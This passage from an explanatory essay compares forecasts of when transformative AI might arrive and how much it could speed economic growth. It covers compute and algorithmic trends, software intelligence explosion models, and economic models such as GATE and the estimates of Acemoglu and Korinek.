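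If the gains depend on scale, smaller increases in training compute would slow measured progress even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. Epoch AI notes that such innovations benefit developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes about two and a half years to grow a thousandfold. If physical compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the same increase takes nearly three and a half years. If algorithmic progress also slows by the same proportion as compute growth on a logarithmic scale, to about 1.9-fold a year, the increase takes four and a half years.

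Nobody has measured how closely algorithmic progress is linked to growth in training compute, and there is some evidence against a close link. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. The effect of a slowdown in training compute also depends on its cause. If chip production slows, developers have less compute for both experiments and training. But if they keep the largest run small to do more experiments, they may find better algorithms faster, though they would lose the gains that come only with larger runs.

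## Whether planned compute growth is enough

If the largest training run keeps growing about fourfold a year, it will reach 2e29 physical FLOP in 2030. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year from 2023, that run will have about 4e32 effective FLOP in 2023 terms (2e29 × 3^7). That would be about four times a requirement of 1e32, but less than 1/2,000 of a requirement of 1e36.

Some published estimates of the required compute are higher than this figure, and others are lower. They assume algorithms from different years, so the table converts the 2030 run's compute to its equivalent under each estimate's algorithms, again assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

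| Estimate | Required FLOP | Algorithms of | 2030 run in the same terms | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, short horizon | 1e31 | 2020 | 1.2e34 | 1,200 times larger |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3e34 | 2020 | 1.2e34 | 2.5 times too small |
| Cotra, long horizon | 1e38 | 2020 | 1.2e34 | over 8,000 times too small |
| Direct Approach, worked example | 3e32 | 2022 | 1.3e33 | 4 times larger |
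| Davidson, 2023 | 1e36 | 2022 | 1.3e33 | 760 times too small |
| 2025 update of Davidson's model | 2e32 | 2022 | 1.3e33 | 7 times larger |
| Barnett's median, 2023 | 1e32 | 2023 | 4.4e32 | 4 times larger |
| *GATE*, default | 3e36 | 2025 | 4.9e31 | over 60,000 times too small |

The run is large enough under four of the eight estimates, but that count is weak evidence because the estimates aren't independent. Davidson and *GATE* both based their requirements on Cotra's, and the 2025 update uses the shape of Davidson's curve. If *GATE*'s figure is in 2020 terms, as Cotra's is, the run is more than 250 times too small.

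### How each input moves the date

The next table gives the year in which the largest run passes a requirement stated in 2023 terms. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's run of about 1e27 physical FLOP in 2026 and treats each yearly figure as the value at the start of that year.

| Annual growth of the largest run | Annual algorithmic progress | 1e32 | 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | 3-fold | 2029 | 2033 |
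| 3.8-fold | 10-fold | 2027 | 2029 |
| 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 2032 | 2038 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2030 | 2034 |
| 3.8-fold until 2030, then 1.49-fold | 3-fold | 2029 | 2035 |
| 3.8-fold until 2030, then 1.49-fold | 3-fold until 2030, then 1.4-fold | 2029 | 2040 |
| 3.8-fold until 2030, then 1.49-fold | 1.3-fold | 2036 | 2050 |

In the last three rows, spending on the largest run stops growing in 2030, and physical compute then grows only as fast as FLOP per dollar. The 1.4-fold rate is based on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

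If growth stays at the rates in the top row, effective compute grows tenfold in slightly less than a year, so a 10,000-fold disagreement about the requirement changes the date by only four years. If both kinds of growth slow in 2030, the same disagreement changes the date by 11 years. People who expect transformative AI around 2030 and people who expect it decades later therefore disagree about growth after 2030 as well as the requirement.

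### The case for 2030

One way to defend an early date is to argue that current models are already close. The 2025 update of Davidson's model did this by estimating that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues similarly for a narrower milestone, the *automated coder*. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

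In a further update from the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated when an automated coder would arrive, based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He put the uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

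The starting uplift and the doubling time are both uncertain. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. The doubling time is based largely on surveys of Anthropic employees, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. With a doubling time of ten months, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

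The group also extrapolated AI revenue and the length of tasks that models can do, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this reassuring. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs, and the group acknowledges that it may have unknowingly favored its existing views. One of the three forecasters gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

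An automated coder would not be transformative AI, since most work isn't programming. The argument for 2030 also requires AI to then speed up its own development. Some forecasters who take that step seriously don't think it is likely soon. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, because models had done so well on very large programming tasks whose results were easy to check.

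### Barnett's forecast

Transformative AI could arrive late even if the compute requirement is low. In the framework that Epoch AI published in 2023, Matthew Barnett centered his estimate of the requirement on 1e32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If his distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a training run of 4e32 effective FLOP has a 58 percent chance of being large enough. Yet Barnett gave transformative AI only an 18 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 34 percent before 2035 and 47 percent before 2043, with a median of 2045.

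Much of the difference comes from what he was forecasting. Barnett dated transformative AI to the first year in which world output or energy use exceeded its previous peak by 30 percent, or in which fewer than a billion people remained alive. A trained model wouldn't bring about such a year until companies had deployed it widely. He also expected substantial delays from regulation, allowed for errors in his forecasting model and gave weight to the slow progress of general-purpose robots. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no major delays. His most likely year was 2029, much earlier than his median, because his distribution had a tail of many decades.

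Barnett nearly ruled out transformative AI before mid-2027, partly because there were too few chips. He estimated that all the AI hardware of 2023 could perform at most 1e22 FLOP per second. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second per brain, that could support 10 million human-equivalent workers, while the human labor force is about 3 billion. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could support about 80 million, which is still far below the human labor force.

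His calculation also left out the help that AI gives to its own development. When Epoch AI switched off the effects of partial automation in Davidson's model, the projected date of full automation moved from 2040 to 2053.

### Erdil's case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten. He started from revenue instead of training compute. He estimated that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the AI industry's revenue would reach that level.

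Erdil used Nvidia's revenue to represent the industry's, because the company publishes it every quarter and its customers include most buyers of AI chips. Extending its exponential trend put the target seven or eight years away. But since early 2023 the growth had been closer to linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace the target would be centuries away. Erdil thought a path between the two was most plausible, with the growth rate falling about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom.

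Revenue has since grown faster than this argument would suggest. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's about 800 percent, and that Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. It argues that anyone with very long timelines must now explain why growth would slow dramatically. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, although 47 percent a quarter still multiplies revenue more than fourfold in a year. These figures also cover only two fast-growing companies, whereas Erdil's target is for the whole industry.

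Erdil's other main argument is about inference compute. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which human brains did not evolve to do, but he estimated that they were less than ten times as fast at the research tasks that agents performed in 2025. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that people do well. If so, AI would need at least as much computation to automate all remote work as the brains now doing that work.

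His benchmark was the combined computing power of all human brains, about 1e25 FLOP per second based on Carlsmith's figure. Nvidia's data center chips could perform 4e21 FLOP per second at the end of 2024. He calculated that in 20 years a dollar would buy 3e20 FLOP, so $10 trillion a year would buy 1e26 FLOP per second, ten times the benchmark.

The comparison with all brains is stricter than his own premise, because only some people do remote work. Whether compute reaches that benchmark also depends on how long spending can grow. The chips of late 2025 could together perform about 2e22 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or 1/500 of the benchmark. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the benchmark around 2032. But with FLOP per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise from nearly $700 billion in 2026 to more than $15 trillion. Unless AI had already made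 the world much richer, no one could pay for that, and reaching the benchmark would take much longer.

Erdil's date for a visible effect on growth was later than his date for remote work. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a 2025 discussion between him and Barnett, puts his median date for US growth above 5 percent a year at roughly 2055 to 2060.

Barnett revised his 2023 distribution slightly after criticism, because he decided he had given too little probability to the years before 2030. His forecast still predates reasoning models, and Erdil's predates most of the growth in revenue from AI agents. Either man might give different dates at the end of 2026.

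### What a slowdown after 2030 would do

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 3.8-fold a year while FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending on that run rises about 2.5-fold a year. World output grows far more slowly, so the growth in spending must eventually slow. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled the effects of such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. At 50 percent reliability, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

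Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Because ideas get harder to find, experimental compute must keep growing exponentially for algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute, including training, had grown at steady exponential rates. In the model, this can happen only if one growth rate is proportional to the other:

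future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

These growth rates are all on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, the doubling time rises from seven months to 14. Progressing from tasks that take a person a week to those that take a month would then take about two years and four months instead of one year and two months.

The researchers used OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. On those projections, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the trend had continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

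As a check, the researchers compared smaller and larger models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in a family share nearly the same algorithms. In both families, time horizon rose at a similar rate with training compute across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but leveled off somewhat at the high end. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test the assumption behind much of the delay, that compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

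Local opposition could also slow growth before money runs short. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

A slowdown would have less effect on the use of abilities AI already has. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that needed $1 billion of compute would cost about $250,000 six years later.

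### Whether better software could replace more chips

The slowdown model assumes that extra researchers can't make up for missing compute. That may be wrong if AI can do the research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, so progress could accelerate with no new hardware. People call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote the process as

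rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, λ accounts for duplicated effort and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labor into one measure of research effort. Its important parameter is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other.

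Once AI can do the research, L grows along with A. If σ is above 1, labor can substitute for compute, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier research suggests this is possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, which would mean even a fixed team of humans could improve algorithms ever faster. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

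They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by checking how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which suggested that compute and researchers were good substitutes. They then estimated σ again, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, because the runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, but companies kept buying them. Under this assumption σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

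The study can't settle the dispute because the answer depends on which assumption is right. It has only 27 observations, and the researchers had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong, since a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

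Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. If compute and labor have equal weight and compute stays fixed, unlimited labor can multiply the speed of progress by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This maximum is about 5 when σ is 0.7 and 32 when σ is 0.83. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible, since unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but might stop it after several orders of magnitude.

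He adds that the scarce input is experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency gains increase the number of experiments as much as the number of AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ above 1, even when neither can replace the other. This argument fails if experiments must stay close to the size of the largest run, because better algorithms improve that run too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute for a decade, so the number of such experiments has dropped, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because research staff grew quickly in the same period and may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

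Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance to a milder event, in which algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months in the decade from 2025 while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He doubts that companies can automate research much earlier than other remote work, and he thinks many algorithmic gains appear only in large runs. But he calls these arguments "not very strong" and thinks that if they are wrong, such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

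Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not be able to work productively at once. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams making the same discovery are worth little more than one. Some steps must also wait for others. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to build and test one improvement before they know what to try next. Standard growth models ignore this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

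In Trammell's model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or methods for dividing and coordinating their work. If those methods improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. AIs doing research have an advantage because copies can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

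### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how compute and labor combine by asking how much each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates by itself, without more people or chips, if

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

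The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 index points. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The researchers roughly estimate that each point on the index raises productivity by 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, produces that fourfold increase. The true figure is probably lower, because people overrate such gains and coding is only part of research. However, each point seems to add more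 than it used to.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, as one recent study suggests, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research inputs may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows AI use by the company's median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

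*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two ways AI could strengthen the feedback: doing the same research with less compute, and taking over tasks that only humans could do. It deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those would stop an explosion.

In mid-2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet design its own successor. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Claude models, and people supervised the work.

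In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

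Both companies could be right about themselves, because AI can do far more of the work without speeding up research if the company still has to wait for experiments or human review. Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of the work, but the condition for acceleration depends on how much more research the whole company completes with each improvement in its models.

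## From automated work to economic growth

In an ordinary economy, the number of workers limits what investment can achieve. A company can buy more machines, but each one adds less if nobody is free to run it. With the weight *GATE* gives to capital, doubling all buildings and machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 27 percent. Investment also can't quickly enlarge the workforce, because raising and educating a person takes about two decades.

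Unlike human labor, AI labor can be expanded by buying chips. If AI workers earn more than they cost, a company can spend the profit on chips to run more of them. Economists call such labor *accumulable*, meaning that investment can increase the stock of it, as with machines. If AI could do every task, and land and raw materials didn't run short, doubling the economy's chips and other capital would double its output.

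In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI automation could speed up growth about tenfold. First, the AI workforce could grow very fast. Second, automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a jump in output. Third, doubling both workers and capital could more than double output (increasing returns to scale), because a larger workforce has more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still consider explosive growth plausible rather than nearly certain.

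The economist Ben Golub doubts that "accumulable labor" is the right description in a review of *GATE* that Epoch AI published. He argues that algorithms, software and specialized equipment accumulate, while the AI workers exist only as long as someone runs the program. His distinction doesn't change the arithmetic, but it means the AI workforce can grow only as fast as its equipment and software allow.

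### Why the remaining tasks limit output

Unlimited AI labor on some tasks doesn't bring unlimited output, because most products need several kinds of work. If AI designs houses for free but people still have to build them, the number of builders limits the number of houses. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottleneck tasks "weak links". He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people must still decide which one to invert.

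*GATE* represents this with two formulas:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, A the level of technology, K physical capital and F a fixed resource such as land. T is total labor input, which combines the labor Tᵢ on each task. Tᵢ includes human workers and, on automated tasks, digital workers. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so the fixed resource never limits output.

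The substitution parameter ρ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. It is always negative in *GATE*, so total labor input falls to zero if any task gets no labor. The more negative it is, the tighter the bottlenecks. The default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1−ρ), or about 0.61. Epoch AI derived the default from published elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy, which may differ from the elasticity between individual tasks. *GATE* allows values of ρ from −5 to −0.2.

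Suppose that people initially spread their work evenly, with one unit of labor on each task, so that T is 1. AI then supplies unlimited labor for 30 percent of tasks. Because ρ is negative, Tᵢ^ρ falls to zero on those tasks, and only the other 70 percent contribute to the average. If the displaced workers can't move to other tasks,

T = 0.7^(1/−0.65) = 1.73

If workers can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much human labor as before, and T rises to 2.47. Even free and unlimited AI labor on nearly a third of all tasks therefore multiplies total labor input by only about two and a half.

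The table shows the same calculation for other values. The first number in each cell is the result if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and the second is the result if they can't.

| ρ | 30 percent automated | 50 percent automated | 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 2.47 / 1.73 | 5.81 / 2.90 | 345 / 35 |
| −1 | 2.04 / 1.43 | 4.00 / 2.00 | 100 / 10 |
| −2 | 1.71 / 1.20 | 2.83 / 1.41 | 32 / 3.2 |
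| −4 | 1.56 / 1.09 | 2.38 / 1.19 | 18 / 1.8 |

At 30 percent automation, letting workers move raises total labor input by 43 percent, and loosening the bottlenecks from a ρ of −4 to −0.65 raises it by 58 percent. At 90 percent automation, total labor input is very large under *GATE*'s default but less than twice its original level if ρ is −4 and workers can't move. This is why Jones argues that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

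These multiples describe how much labor input increases, not how quickly. If physical capital stays fixed, a 2.47-fold increase in labor input raises output by 80 percent. If capital eventually grows in proportion to output, output also rises 2.47-fold. A 2.47-fold rise in output over 5 years is growth of about 20 percent a year, but over 20 years it is less than 5 percent a year, so much of the dispute about growth rates is about how quickly the rise would happen.

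### What happens to growth in GATE

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports the results of running the whole model. With the default settings, world output grows more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

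The limiting case suggests that most of this growth comes from how quickly tasks are automated. *GATE* treats 10 percent of tasks as automated from the start, so raising the share to 30 percent can multiply labor input by at most about 1.9. That increase produces growth of 20 percent a year only if it happens within a few years. It happens that quickly in the model because an imaginary planner invests far more in AI than real companies do.

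Under the model's default settings, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. According to the model's automation curve, GPT-6 Astra is still too small to automate anything new.

They also ran a version with three sources of friction: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. World output then grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Explosive growth still occurs, but only around full automation. The assumption that workers can't move is severe. In the limiting case, it reduces the gain in labor input at 40 percent automation from 3.7-fold to 2.2-fold.

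Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither skeptics of explosive growth nor believers in it have good grounds for confidence. But the frictions they added don't cover some of the skeptics' main objections. *GATE* doesn't model how slowly companies adopt new technology, the robots needed for manual work or the power of large firms to restrict supply. It also leaves out some things that could speed up growth, since it holds technology constant outside chips and AI software. Golub adds that ρ will probably change as AI improves, and that new tasks may appear, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs designed by AI. He suspects that many of the model's predictions would not hold if ρ changed.

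### Acemoglu's estimate

At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years. The core of his estimate is a gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks it into four factors:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

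One estimate of AI's effect on productivity multiplies four figures: tasks that AI could affect account for 20 percent of GDP, using AI is profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, it saves 27 percent of their labor cost, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of their total cost. The result is a 0.66 percent rise in productivity over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel instead used 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and got 6.8 percent, about ten times as much. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the difference comes from the share of tasks that AI can affect.

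Acemoglu's figure is low mainly because AI takes over only 4.6 percent of work in his calculation (0.20 × 0.23). Bottlenecks play no part, since his formula has no substitution parameter. Even *GATE*'s production function would give a small effect with that input, because unlimited AI labor on 4.6 percent of tasks raises total labor input by only 13 percent. Someone who accepts *GATE*'s economics could therefore still make a forecast close to Acemoglu's if they expected AI to spread that little in ten years.

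### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different assumptions would mean for the United States by 2030. It doesn't assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
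| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, at 15 percent a year by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. GDP rises more than productivity in all three scenarios, because automated work needs additional machines, which also add to output.

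The extreme scenario is closer to *GATE* than their headline results suggest. In that scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent of work and growth is 15 percent a year. In *GATE*, growth is more than 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. But Korinek and colleagues count the work that people actually do with AI or hand over to it, not all the work AI could help with. People use AI for only 60 percent of that work, so it has to affect half of all tasks to reach 30 percent.

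Three other assumptions keep growth lower than in *GATE*. AI makes a task up to 55 percent cheaper, whereas the digital workers in *GATE* can become so numerous that labor on an automated task is practically free. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, equivalent to a ρ of −1. Capital responds slowly, with a 1 percent rise in its rental price increasing its supply by only 3 percent.

AI's effect on research adds almost nothing to economic growth by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that research still depends on physical tasks and that new ideas get harder to find. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they regard their estimate as a likely lower bound.

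### The case for 4 to 5 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive economic growth, but they doubt that the model's assumptions will hold.

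They advise asking how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7 percent a year, and they consider even that a massive change. One that grows 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This exercise shows how large an economy would become at a high growth rate, but it can't rule out such growth, because intuitions about income come from economies in which people do most of the work.

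Moll and Imas list five conditions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

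The last condition may not be necessary. *GATE* reaches double-digit growth even when technology outside computing stays constant, and the extreme scenario reaches it with almost no effect from new ideas. Both results still depend on AI itself improving quickly.

The second condition is harder to dismiss because, as automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things that still need human work, such as personal care, or scarce resources, such as land. The automated part of the economy could then grow enormously without adding much to measured growth.

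Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a loose test of their baseline, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent.

### Which assumptions separate the estimates

The gain from automation depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Spread over 20 years, that adds less than one percentage point a year to growth. The formula for workers who can't move also gives a 19 percent rise when half of tasks are automated and ρ is −4. With *GATE*'s ρ of −0.65, labor input would rise by 190 percent.

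How a model treats physical work matters just as much. *GATE* puts physical tasks on the same automation curve as office tasks, so enough training compute eventually automates everything. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030. If AI takes over only cognitive work, the physical half of the economy eventually limits output, however many chips there are.

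If machines could do all the physical work too, the limit on growth would be how fast the economy could build more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this speed from US government tables that list what each industry buys from the others. With full automation but no other new technology, an economy that concentrated on the industries needed to reproduce itself could double in about a year. This is the maximum growth rate, and it assumes the robots already exist.

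Land and natural resources could limit economic growth. In *GATE*, users can give them a weight μ of up to 0.3. At 0.3, doubling both labor and capital raises output by only 62 percent, so growth slows unless technology improves. The default weight is zero, which removes this limit.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate from US data that machines' productivity at the task level has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mostly by moving work to machines that keep improving quickly, and the benefit takes time to build up. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, partly because he thinks automation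 will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises the related objection that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognized the model's parts ten years ago, so it is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to break with past automation. The historical data can show how earlier machines affected growth, but none of those machines could take over most cognitive work.

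So far, adoption has been slow enough to fit the lower estimates. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most American companies used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly. AI's effect on national productivity appeared small, and a recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. This doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

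### Compute as a limit on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo examines a much later stage, when AI can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As compute expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with the supply of compute.

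In this economy, the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's output eventually limits that worker's wage. If an employee asked for more, the employer could use AI instead. This cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what the compute could earn in its best other use. Skills that take more compute to reproduce would therefore pay more, regardless of how hard they are for people to learn.

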